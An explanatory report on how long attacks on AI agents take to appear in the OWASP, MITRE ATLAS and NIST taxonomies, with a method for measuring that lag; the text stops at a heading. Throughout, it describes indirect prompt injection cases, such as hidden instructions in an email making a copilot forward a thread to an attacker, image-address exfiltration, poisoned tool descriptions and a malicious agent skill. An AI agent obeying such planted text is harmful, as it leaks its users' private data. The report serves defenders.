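# How long AI agent exploits take to enter security taxonomies

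## What are agent exploits, and which taxonomies list them?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading email or running code. An agent exploit is an attack that turns those actions against the agent's user or owner, usually by inserting the attacker's text into the model's input. Researchers have regularly published such attacks since 2023, and few defenders have time to read every paper. Defenders, auditors and makers of security tools work from taxonomies, which are published, structured lists of attacks or risks. Three are relevant to this report, from OWASP (a non-profit foundation for software security), MITRE (an American non-profit research organisation) and NIST (the US standards institute).

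People build tests and checklists from security taxonomies, so an attack missing from a taxonomy can easily be missing from those too. This makes it useful to know how long a newly disclosed attack takes to get an entry, and why some take longer than others.

### From chatbot to agent

A plain chatbot takes a message and returns text, so tricking it produces a bad answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output, for example by calling a function the model selected, and puts the result into the next prompt. Suppose a user asks an agent to find last week's invoice and forward it to the accounts department. The model names a mail-search tool and search terms, the software runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt, and the model then names the tool for sending mail.

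OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, lists planning, memory and tool use as the typical components of an agent. Memory may last for one session or persist across many. Most agents also have standing instructions, which come from the developer or from a file in the user's project. These are added to the prompt before the user types anything. An agent that does office work also needs private data, which it often accesses with the user's own permissions.

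Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The agent acts as a client and reaches each tool or data source through a server. The server supplies a tool description, which explains what the tool does and how to call it. This description is added to the model's prompt regardless of who wrote it.

A trick that would be a nuisance in a chatbot can do more harm in an agent. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run arbitrary code or steal data from the agent's environment. OWASP uses an older computer security term, "confused deputy", for an agent that has more privileges than the person directing it and cannot distinguish an authorised request from an injected one.

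### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of text, which combines the developer's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the email that the agent has just opened. Programmers largely fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never parses the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. A developer can mark where outside text begins and train the model to give that text less authority. This helps, but the model has only learned a tendency to respond to such markers, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats it. OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry from an earlier edition of its list for language-model applications, concludes that no fool-proof prevention exists within the model. Vassilev and colleagues likewise find that current defences do not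 give full protection.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system and indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads on someone else's behalf. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they had built themselves. They found that instructions on a web page could steer the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar even when the person viewing the page couldn't see them. They argued that when a model has access to outside content, processing untrusted text is much like executing untrusted code. They also described how attackers could deliver the text through pages that a search would turn up, code in public repositories, and emails to people whose assistants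 read their mail.

Nobody can guarantee that every prompt injection will be blocked, so much of the practical advice is about limiting the damage. In the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP advises designers to assume that the boundary around the model's instructions will eventually fail, and to limit what the model is allowed to do when that happens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

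### Three exploit classes

An exploit class is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism, not a single vulnerability in one product. Three classes, all built on indirect prompt injection, are the test cases for the taxonomies.

Tool poisoning means hiding malicious instructions or behaviour in a tool that an agent trusts. Poisoned tool descriptions are one form of it. The model reads the descriptions of its connected tools before it chooses one, so a planted instruction can take effect even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool.

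In zero-click exfiltration, an enterprise copilot (an assistant with access to a company's mail and files) retrieves a message or document from outside the company while answering an ordinary question, then sends private data to the attacker. The victim doesn't click or approve anything.

Attackers can poison agent instruction files, such as a rules file or AGENTS.md in a code repository, which an agent reads as standing orders. Text slipped into one of these files can steer the coding agent of anyone who works on a copy of that repository.

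### What each taxonomy is for

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes ranked lists of risks, and its GenAI Security Project maintains two for AI. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models (LLMs). The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers agents, and OWASP (2025) offers it as a starting point for builders, defenders and decision-makers. The LLM list has only ten entries, and OWASP calls it an awareness document that represents a broad consensus about the most critical risks.

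Each entry is therefore a risk, often a broad one. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (more functionality, permissions or autonomy than the job needs), supply-chain risks, and data or model poisoning. The lower half consists of unbounded consumption, misinformation (which does not require an attacker), exposure of hidden context such as system prompts, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the technology behind semantic search), and careless handling of model output.

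The ranking rests partly on judgement. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP says this is because teams already work hard to stop it, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from those databases.

Entries are a page or two long. The older OWASP text on prompt injection has a description, five common examples, five preventive measures and five attack scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and a hidden instruction makes the model insert an image whose address contains a summary of the conversation. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends that summary to the attacker. Besides the lists, OWASP publishes longer threat guides such as *Agentic AI*, which contains a reference architecture for agents, a threat taxonomy, mitigations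 and four example systems.

MITRE, which runs federally funded research centres in the United States, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as a living knowledge base that draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them. Analysts use it to assess threats and plan such tests. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a recent expansion of its coverage of agents and language models, part of a phase of work that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

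ATLAS is a matrix of tactics and techniques. Tactics are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as reconnaissance or exfiltration, and techniques are the methods for reaching them. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 16 tactics and 178 techniques, though the number of techniques changes as MITRE adds to the matrix.

Each technique has a short entry with an identifier, a definition of about a paragraph, the tactic it serves, and a maturity label (Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized) that rates the strength of the evidence. The entry links to mitigations and case studies. For example, PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the data, lists AML.T0068, the technique of disguising an injected prompt, under defence evasion with a maturity of Demonstrated. One linked case study describes a June 2025 exercise in which researchers at Backslash Security used an MCP tool to inject instructions into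 Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent. Other case studies record crimes. MITRE cites an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that cost more than $77 million.

The NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, is a reference report that lists terms and attack classes. Vassilev and colleagues based it on a review of the research literature and wrote it to give later standards and practice guides a common language. Its guidance is voluntary, and they do not claim that the list is exhaustive. The report separates predictive AI from generative AI, then sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to violate: availability, integrity or privacy. It has further headings for misuse and supply-chain attacks. An entry typically has a name, an identifier such as NISTAML.015, and some prose with references to papers. Some attacks, such as indirect prompt injection, appear under several headings. The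 March 2025 edition has a two-paragraph section on agents, with no identifier for that section.

### One malicious email, four lists

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's agentic list, describes a simple attack that any of these taxonomies should be able to classify. An attacker sends an email into an organisation with a prompt injection hidden in the thread. Later, an employee asks a copilot to summarise the thread. The copilot instead follows the hidden instructions and sends out a reply containing the full conversation and earlier attachments.

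Sotiropoulos classifies this exploit as ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes that category as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decision path. In OWASP's LLM list, the same email involves two risks, because the attack enters through prompt injection and results in sensitive information disclosure.

ATLAS breaks the attack into steps. The planted text falls under MITRE's *Indirect* (AML.T0051.001), defined as injection through a separate data channel that the model ingests. This is a sub-technique of MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, which also has direct and triggered forms. The theft fits MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage*, which includes leaks from data sources connected to the model.

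AI 100-2 (Vassilev et al.) classifies the method of entry as NISTAML.015 and the theft as NISTAML.039, "compromising connected resources". Under NISTAML.039 it gives almost the same example, in which an attacker prompts a model in an email client to forward certain emails to the attacker's inbox.

| Taxonomy | The planted instruction | The theft of data |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | LLM01, Prompt Injection | LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure |
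| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | ASI01 again |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, Indirect | AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage |
| NIST AI 100-2 | NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection | NISTAML.039, Compromising Connected Resources |

The email attack fits an entry in every taxonomy, but no entry in the table is titled "zero-click theft from a copilot". A strict reader could say that the class has no entry, while a generous one could say that the taxonomies covered it as soon as they covered indirect prompt injection. OWASP has taken the generous view at least once. In *Agentic AI*, it adds no new threat for the supply chain of agent tools because it considers that risk already covered by the supply-chain entry in the LLM list. Any figure for how long an attack took to enter a taxonomy depends on which reading is used.

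### Taxonomies and CVE

A taxonomy also differs from a vulnerability register. The best-known register, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), gives an identifier to a single flaw in a particular product, so that vendors and customers know they are discussing the same bug. If one vendor's copilot leaks mail through a hidden instruction, that flaw can have a CVE record, and a similar flaw in a rival's copilot would need another. Fixing the product resolves the flaw in that record, but a taxonomy entry for the exploit class stays useful because the mechanism may work on other products. CWE, a related catalogue of weakness types, is closer to a taxonomy. OWASP (2026) maps the risks in its latest LLM list to CWE, ATLAS and NIST.

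An attack on an agent can therefore have a CVE number, a patch and plenty of press coverage while its class is still missing from all three taxonomies. The delay here is the time from the first public disclosure of the class to its inclusion in a taxonomy, regardless of how quickly the vendor fixed the product.

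## How does a reported attack become an entry?

A researcher who discovers a new attack on agents has no single place to register it. Volunteers write OWASP's lists, and almost anyone can join. MITRE accepts submissions from the public but decides what goes into ATLAS. NIST works mainly from published research, so the usual way into AI 100-2 is to write a paper that NIST considers worth citing.

### OWASP's volunteers

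The Agentic Security Initiative, a group within the GenAI Security Project, carries out OWASP's work on agents. In February 2025 it released *Agentic AI*, the threat guide described above. Over the following months it added a guide to threat modelling, advice on building agents securely, and short papers on newer topics such as MCP. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dated 9 December 2025, drew on all of these publications.

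*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) reports that OWASP released an early public draft of the list and received thousands of comments. National cybersecurity agencies, vendors, regulators and researchers reviewed the text, as did a board of invited experts. The board included Apostol Vassilev of NIST, lead author of AI 100-2; two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team; and Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. According to OWASP (2025), the whole effort took more than a year and had input from over 100 people.

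Someone with a new attack could therefore join the group or comment on the draft. It is less clear who decides whether the attack deserves its own entry. Sotiropoulos chaired the list and Katz co-led it, so they presumably had much influence over this, but their account doesn't mention a vote or a rule for settling disputes.

Sotiropoulos and his co-authors say they designed the ten entries to respond to incidents, and they name a specific case for six of them. For Agent Goal Hijack, they cite EchoLeak, an attack that turned a copilot into a channel for stealing data. In that account, they name no case for the other four, which are identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. An incident helps a risk become an entry, but the group seems willing to include a risk it considers likely without one.

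OWASP released version 1.1 of the threat guide together with the Top 10. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call this version a minor update to align the guide with the new list. The guide and the list have separate dates, so an attack could have appeared in the guide in February and in the Top 10 ten months later.

A separate OWASP project maintains a Top 10 for MCP, first issued as a beta in 2025. Its much narrower scope leaves more room for attacks on tools and the servers that supply them.

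### Votes and incidents in the LLM list

Practitioners vote to rank the risks in the Top 10 for LLM Applications. This ranking has been the main basis of every edition, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary that quotes the new edition at several points. OWASP (2026) says that for the 2026 edition, it also tested the community's expertise against thousands of real incidents and used the results to refine the ranking. Invicti gives the weights, which are not in OWASP's announcement.

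The team collected 7,714 incidents involving language models from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. It then weighed the pattern in the incidents against the result of the vote, with the vote counting for three-quarters and the incidents for one-quarter. Cyber Security News reports the same figures and adds that some incidents came from repositories of AI harms. Invicti calls the weighting deliberately conservative, since a single year of data shouldn't override the judgment of hundreds of people who attack and defend these systems daily.

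In outline, the calculation is:

combined score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

This can't be only a plain average of ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote but missed the top ten on incidents alone, so its best possible average rank would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Invicti says the vote and the data matched fully on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second overall. If it ranked second in both, its average would be 2, which would have put it ahead of prompt injection. So OWASP either weighted something finer than ranks, such as shares of the vote, or adjusted the result by judgement. Judgement seems more likely, since Invicti says prompt injection kept the top place mainly because of the "defense effect", OWASP's name for strong defences keeping the incident count low.

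The disagreement was reversed for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. This was the widest gap in the list. Misinformation finished seventh, up from ninth in the previous edition. Both the vote and the incident data supported excessive agency's rise from sixth to third.

All of this affects the order of broad risks, but it matters less for a new exploit class, which will rarely be broad enough to compete for one of ten places. The editors are more likely to widen an existing entry. In 2026 they extended prompt injection to cover instructions hidden in images or audio, and injections that persist in an agent's memory. They also expanded the entry on careless output handling, a change that isn't visible from its title or its fall from fifth to tenth. The entry now covers software that automatically fetches outside resources named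 in a model's output, which is how the image trick described earlier sends a conversation to an attacker.

The editors also divided attacks between OWASP's two lists by whether the model is one component of an application or acts on its own. Some attacks fit both descriptions, and the entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption refer readers to the agentic list. A new attack on an agent can therefore enter one list well before the other, depending on which list's next edition comes out first.

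### Submissions to MITRE

Outsiders can reach the ATLAS team in several ways. In a report on the open-source agent OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) invites readers to comment on its techniques, submit case studies, or report incidents to a separate database. Companies can also join MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research organisation, and work on ATLAS directly.

A case study describes one attack and maps its steps to ATLAS techniques. The ATLAS website checks an uploaded case study against a fixed format, according to project documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data* page. This check can catch a missing field, but people still have to judge whether the attack is real and whether ATLAS already covers it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) notes that the September 2025 release included a case study submitted by a user.

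Incident reports are more private. Liaghati and Baker (2024) explain that companies share incidents under a data-sharing agreement, and that MITRE stores them in a protected database and can then pass anonymised versions to a trusted group. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) write in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that the report form builds on an existing standard format for threat data. They consider it vital to record which AI components and users were affected, who attacked, and how the attack was noticed. This suits companies that don't want to publicise a breach, but it also means the public can't tell how many reports arrive or how many of them lead to a new technique.

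New techniques often come from case studies. Colter and colleagues say that their research on recent attacks led to four additions in the 2024 update. Two of them concern hallucinations. An attacker finds out which names a model tends to invent, then publishes something under one of those names. For instance, if a chatbot keeps recommending a software package that doesn't exist, the attacker can create a package with that name and put malicious code in it.

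A later example is SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API to pass commands to compromised machines and collect their replies. It was hard to spot because the traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI service. Zenity contributed to the ATLAS case study on SesameOp (AML.CS0042). The case study inspired a broader technique, AI Service API (AML.T0096), which also covers other attackers who hide in the traffic of an AI service. MITRE published both in its first update of 2026.

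### What counts as evidence for ATLAS

MITRE accepts attacks into ATLAS that it would refuse for the older ATT&CK. MITRE's *Contribute* page for ATT&CK rules out hypothetical techniques, laboratory-only proofs of concept, and behaviour seen only in red-team exercises. Submitters must point to real adversaries. MITRE also asks them to search the existing entries first and explain how their example differs, and warns that many contributions strengthen an old entry instead of creating a new one.

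A rule like that would keep many agent attacks out of ATLAS, because researchers often demonstrate them before any criminal is known to have used them. MITRE instead admits the weaker evidence and labels it. Since September 2025 the ATLAS data has given each technique one of three levels of maturity:

- Feasible: someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
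- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The label applies to the technique as a whole, so it can overstate the evidence for a particular attack. In one proof of concept in MITRE's OpenClaw report, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that gives the agent new abilities, and uploaded it to a public registry. They also exploited weaknesses in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. The same report lists the matching technique, supply-chain compromise through AI software, as Realized, which can be accurate because attackers had already used the broader technique elsewhere. A reader who wants to know whether criminals have poisoned agent skills would still have to read the case studies.

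A technique's maturity label can also change while its definition stays the same. A technique may enter ATLAS as Feasible and later move to Realized, so its current label may be newer than its entry.

### MITRE's partners and Zenity

Much of the recent growth of ATLAS came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with its member companies. Colter and colleagues name 15 partners in the first phase, including Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and HiddenLayer. Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, counts 16 supporting members. For the phase that ended in April 2026, Cunningham and Dotter list 16, including several banks, Siemens and Fortinet. That phase also produced new submission workflows that let anyone propose techniques and mitigations as well as case studies.

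The partners supply material from their own work. In the first phase, Booz Allen Hamilton gathered research on attacks that reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Standard Chartered warned that attackers could strip the safeguards from models whose weights they can download. Such contributions don't always produce a new technique; the Booz Allen material, for example, illustrated one that ATLAS already had.

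The largest single batch of agent techniques came from a collaboration between MITRE and Zenity, a company that appears on neither list of partners. Zenity had built its own AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open-source catalogue based on its research and other people's published work, and the two organizations adapted parts of it for ATLAS. Zenity counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques, which MITRE released in September 2025 in version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data.

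Several of the 14 techniques involve an agent's memory and context. An attacker may plant instructions that persist in the agent's long-term memory or in a single conversation thread. Others involve the agent's configuration. An attacker can read it to discover the agent's tools, search it for passwords, or modify it to affect every agent that shares the file. Another technique uses the agent's own tools to exfiltrate private data. The attacker gets the agent to put the data into an email, document or customer record that it has permission to write.

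MITRE lists 15 additions in that release, one more than Zenity does. The extra item is Triggered, a form of prompt injection that takes effect when a later event occurs. MITRE also renamed an existing technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation. Anyone dating the technique by its new name would place its first appearance in September 2025, but ATLAS had listed it earlier under the old name.

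Zenity contributed again to the first update of 2026. Besides AI Service API, it describes four techniques:

- harvesting credentials through an agent's tools
- placing poisoned data where those tools will retrieve it
- using the tools to destroy data
- "AI agent clickbait", in which a web page lures a browsing agent into clicking a link or copying malicious code

Zenity sells products against such attacks, so it has an interest in seeing them in a well-known catalogue. An attack may therefore have a better chance of entry if a vendor is pushing for its inclusion. This is no reason to doubt the techniques themselves, which outsiders can check against the published research.

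Some people also take part in more than one process. Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, and NIST's Vassilev both sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list. If an attack appears in two taxonomies at about the same time, the entries may not be independent judgements.

MITRE clears its material for public release. The September 2025 update and the OpenClaw report both carry an approval statement with a case number. MITRE approved the OpenClaw report on 9 February 2026, six days after the last incident it covers, so clearance can be quick. MITRE's public pages don't list a typical clearance time for routine updates.

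### NIST's editions

NIST bases AI 100-2 on a literature review and has no submission form comparable to MITRE's, so a researcher influences the report mostly by publishing, or by commenting when NIST asks for comments. For the first edition, NIST released a public draft in March 2023 and the final text about ten months later, in January 2024.

The second edition, AI 100-2e2025, received editorial approval on 20 March 2025, and NIST published it on 24 March. The literature search and writing had to be finished before approval, so an attack disclosed in early March would have had little chance of inclusion. NIST doesn't use maturity labels like those in ATLAS, so a reader has to consult the paper cited as evidence to see whether the attack worked on a real product or only in an experiment.

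NIST also has other work under way on the security of agents:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's unit for work with AI companies, issued a request for information on securing AI agents in January 2026. Comments closed in March.
- The control overlays adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, with planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents. NIST published a concept paper for them in August 2025.
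- The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025.

It is unconfirmed whether NIST has since finished the overlays or the profile, or issued a third edition of AI 100-2. The three projects cover what defenders should do and don't classify attacks, so an attack mentioned in one of them would still lack an entry in AI 100-2.

NIST's AI documents are easily confused because people often call them all "NIST". Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 LLM list maps its risks to nine outside frameworks, two of them from NIST: the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion for generative AI. AI 100-2 is not among the nine.

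### Release dates since 2023

The year in a title isn't always the year of release. OWASP published its 2025 LLM list in November 2024, and NIST's e2023 edition came out in January 2024. Announcements can also come later than the documents. OWASP dates its 2026 LLM list 3 August 2026 but issued the press release on 2 September, so using the press release date would add 30 days to the lag.

MITRE's list of ATLAS updates gives only the month of each update and ends in October 2025. Some of those updates may contain no new attacks, because MITRE also revises the website and updates ATLAS to match new versions of ATT&CK. The November 2025 and February 2026 version numbers come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the vendor Vectra AI. The guide dates the Zenity techniques to October 2025, but MITRE dates them to September, and the table uses MITRE's date. The table omits the MCP Top 10, whose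 exact release date is harder to establish.

| Period | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | None | January, February, April | Public draft, March |
| July–December 2023 | LLM Top 10 version 1.0, August; version 1.1, October | October | None |
| January–June 2024 | None | January, March | e2023, January |
| July–December 2024 | LLM Top 10, 2025 edition, November | October, with the first Secure AI additions | None |
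| January–June 2025 | *Agentic AI* threat guide, February | March, April | e2025, 24 March |
| July–December 2025 | Agentic Top 10, 9 December; threat guide version 1.1, same release | August; September (5.0.0, with the Zenity techniques); October; November (5.1.0) | None |
| January–June 2026 | None | First update of the year; February (5.4.0); April, by then on a monthly schedule | None confirmed |
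| July–September 2026 | LLM Top 10, 2026 edition, 3 August | Monthly schedule, individual dates unconfirmed | None confirmed |

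## How can the lag be measured?

The lag is the time between the first disclosure of an exploit class and its inclusion in a taxonomy. How these two dates are chosen can change the result by more than a year.

The length of the lag depends on which events mark its start and end, as an invented example shows. On 1 March 2024, academics publish a paper outlining how an attack might work. In January 2025, a security company gets the attack working on a commercial agent and tells the vendor privately. The company publishes its findings on 1 April 2025, and criminals start using the attack on 1 September. A taxonomy mentions the attack in an example on 1 December 2025 and gives it an entry on 31 March 2026. The lag is 760 days from the academic paper to the entry, but 91 days from the first criminal use to the example. Both figures are correct, so anyone comparing taxonomies has to use the same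 start and end events for all of them.

### When the clock starts

Measuring the lag from the earliest research precedent gives credit to whoever had the idea first, but precedents are much easier to recognise in hindsight. Most new attacks on agents resemble something older, and a determined reader can usually find a paper that nearly describes them, so the choice of how far back to start becomes subjective.

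The private report to a vendor has a definite date, but the public often learns that date late or never. OWASP and NIST also can't write about an attack they haven't been told about. MITRE is a partial exception because it receives some incident reports in confidence.

The date of first criminal use matters most to victims, but it's often unknown. All three taxonomies also accept attacks that only researchers have carried out, so an entry could easily come before the first crime. Measuring from that crime would then make a slow taxonomy look fast.

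The rest of this report measures the lag from first public disclosure, meaning the earliest public post, talk or paper that shows the mechanism working. This is usually easy to date, and from that day both defenders and editors could have known about the attack. The measure leaves out the time a vendor spends on a fix before anyone publishes, which can be months. If an earlier precedent or private report is known, it is better to list its date separately than to move the starting date.

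The lag must also be measured from the first disclosure of the class of weakness. Finding the same weakness in a second product or giving it a new name doesn't change the start date.

### When the clock stops

An attack can be included in a taxonomy at three levels:

- Broad coverage: an existing general entry includes the attack without naming it.
- Named mention: the text of an entry, an example or a case study names the attack.
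- Own entry: the class has its own category, technique or sub-technique.

Each level gets its own lag, so one attack can have up to three lags per taxonomy and nine in all. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a short lag to broad coverage and a long lag to a dedicated entry describe different things. A broad entry may be enough for a tester who already understands indirect prompt injection, but someone who works through a checklist line by line may need the attack's name.

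Broad coverage is the hardest level to judge, because a vague enough entry covers almost anything. "Sensitive information disclosure," for example, describes the result of every data theft, whatever the method. A sensible rule is to count an entry only if its definition fits both how the attack works and the damage it does, though people will still disagree about some cases.

Broad coverage can also produce a negative lag, where a fitting entry existed before the attack was disclosed. ATLAS's entry for indirect prompt injection is dated 25 October 2023, so an attack of that kind first disclosed on 25 October 2025 would have a lag of minus 731 days at this level. The editors may just have written a broad definition, without foreseeing the attack.

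For OWASP and NIST, the lag ends on the date of the finished document. Drafts don't count because editors can still remove an entry, and later press releases don't count either. Exact dates are harder to find for ATLAS because MITRE's list of updates gives only months. The best source for them is the data behind the ATLAS website.

### Reading the ATLAS data file

MITRE distributes ATLAS as a structured text file. In version 2026.07 (MITRE, 2026), each technique has a name, a description, an identifier, a maturity label and two dates. The created-date is supposed to show when the entry began, and the modified-date when someone last changed it. Both dates can mislead anyone who uses them to measure the lag.

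An entry's created-date is often earlier than its publication. Escape to Host, in which an attacker breaks out of an agent's sandbox, has a created-date of 30 January 2026 in the file, but Vectra AI places it in the February release. Four techniques that Zenity describes as part of the first update of 2026, including AI agent clickbait, have a created-date of 25 November 2025. If that update was their first publication, they became public at least 37 days after their created-date.

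The file can also date a technique later than its announcement. MITRE listed Triggered, the delayed form of prompt injection, among the additions of September 2025, but the file dates it to 4 November. The gap is larger for the two techniques that exploit hallucinated names. Colter and colleagues described them as additions in the 2024 update, but the file dates both to 12 March 2025. They may have reached the public data after the announcement, or someone may have reset the dates when reorganising the file. The file doesn't show which, so a lag calculated from it alone could be wrong by several months.

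Renaming causes a different problem, because a renamed technique keeps its old created-date. AI Agent Tool Invocation, formerly called LLM Plugin Compromise, is still dated 25 October 2023, so the new name looks almost two years older in the current file than it is.

An entry's description can be newer than its created-date. The prompt injection entry in MITRE ATLAS dates from October 2023, but its description now mentions the Triggered form, which ATLAS added in 2025. So the created-date can't show when a description first mentioned a particular attack.

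The modified-date rarely shows when a phrase was added. Most techniques in the file share the same one, 27 May 2026, which suggests a bulk edit. The header also gives that date for the whole collection, although the file contains entries created later, on 30 June and 31 July. To find out when a phrase first appeared, someone has to search old copies of the file for the earliest one that contains it.

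Merging entries makes the lag look longer, the opposite effect to renaming, because the combined entry gets a new date. Vectra AI lists the technique for publishing a poisoned agent tool as part of the February 2026 release, but the technique seems to have since been merged into a broader entry dated 31 July 2026. Using the newer date would add about five months to the lag.

MITRE ATLAS identifiers can't replace dates, because they don't always follow the order in which techniques were created. AML.T0096 has a created-date of 24 December 2025, a month later than AML.T0097. Gaps in the numbering are more useful. For example, the file skips from AML.T0103 to AML.T0105, so MITRE may have removed or merged a technique that is worth looking for.

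The created-date is still usually the only exact day available for an ATLAS technique, so the lags below use it unless a release note or an older copy contradicts it. Most of the lags should be right to within a few weeks, and a ten-day difference between ATLAS and another taxonomy therefore means very little.

### Attacks that still have no entry

Some attacks have no entry yet, so their lag has no end date. Leaving them out would make a taxonomy look faster than it is. Suppose one attack took 100 days to get an entry, another took 200, and a third still has none after 600. The average of the two finished cases is 150 days. Counting the third at 600 days raises the average to 300, and the true figure will be higher.

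Open cases therefore appear as "at least n days", counted to the last date the taxonomy is known to have lacked the entry. An attack disclosed on 1 January 2026 and still absent on 1 October would have a lag of at least 273 days. Statisticians call such data right-censored, and medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The median can often be calculated even when the mean can't. In the example above, the median is 200 days, however long the third attack takes to enter the taxonomy.

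Three exploit classes are too few for any statistical method to give a reliable average for agent attacks in general. They are also not a random sample. Tool poisoning, zero-click exfiltration and poisoned instruction files are all well known, and publicity brings attacks to the attention of taxonomy editors. Editors probably add obscure attacks later, if at all.

Part of this bias comes from tracing ATLAS entries back to the original blog posts, which is easy but finds only attacks that made it into ATLAS. A fairer study would start with disclosures, such as every attack on agents presented at one year's security conferences, and follow each one forward. It would take a long time and need clear rules for deciding which presentations described a new class of attack.

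### The expected wait

Even a perfectly diligent editor can't add an attack on the day it appears. How long an attack should take depends on three quantities:

- R is the review time, from public disclosure until the entry is ready.
- T is the number of days between releases.
- F is the length of the content freeze, the period before each release when editors accept nothing new.

An entry that is ready must first wait for a cutoff, which falls F days before a release. Cutoffs are T days apart, like the releases. If the entry is equally likely to be ready on any day of the cycle, its wait for the next cutoff is anywhere between 0 and T days, with an average of T/2. It then waits another F days for publication. So:

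mean lag = R + T/2 + F

The lag ranges from R + F, when the entry is ready just in time for a cutoff, to R + F + T, when it just misses one.

A hypothetical taxonomy has a review time of 60 days and a freeze of 30 days. If it is released twice a year, T is about 182 days and the mean lag is 60 + 91 + 30 = 181 days, with individual lags ranging from 90 to 272 days. With monthly releases, T is 30 days and the mean lag falls to 60 + 15 + 30 = 105 days, with a range of 90 to 120 days.

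ATT&CK follows the twice-yearly schedule, with major releases every April and October, according to MITRE's *Version History*. From October 2023 to April 2026, the gaps between them ranged from 173 to 191 days and averaged 182. ATLAS seems to be closer to the monthly schedule, since MITRE labels its data file by year and month and dates groups of new techniques to 30 March, 22 April, 30 June and 31 July 2026. The values of R and F in the example are made up because MITRE's public pages don't give them.

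In the example, releasing six times as often saves 76 days, or about 42% of the lag. Review and the freeze together take 90 days, so changing the release schedule alone can't bring the mean lag below that. After the switch to monthly releases, the editors would gain more by shortening the review than by publishing every week. A 30-day freeze would also make little sense on a monthly schedule, because the next release would close to new material on the day the last one came out. Cutting the freeze to five days would bring the mean down to 80 days.

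The formula assumes regular releases. When the gaps vary, the average wait for a cutoff is longer than half the average gap, because more entries become ready during the long gaps than during the short ones. The average wait is then the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice the sum of the gaps. For example, if a taxonomy has two updates a year, with alternating gaps of 30 and 335 days, the average gap is still about 182 days, but the average wait for a cutoff is 155 days instead of 91.

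The estimate also assumes that editors accept an entry at the first cutoff. They may want more evidence, or not consider the attack important enough yet. If they accept a waiting entry with probability p at each cutoff, it misses (1 − p)/p cutoffs on average, and each miss adds T days. At p = 0.5 that is one extra cycle, so the mean lag rises from 181 to 363 days with twice-yearly releases and from 105 to 135 days with monthly ones. This is probably the better argument for frequent releases, because a rejection adds much less delay when the next chance is a month away.

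Real disclosures aren't spread evenly over the year either. Many come out at the big security conferences, so a cutoff just before a conference is worse than one just after. Editors can also hurry when an attack is in the news, which shortens R for the attacks people are most likely to study.

### How long prompt injection took

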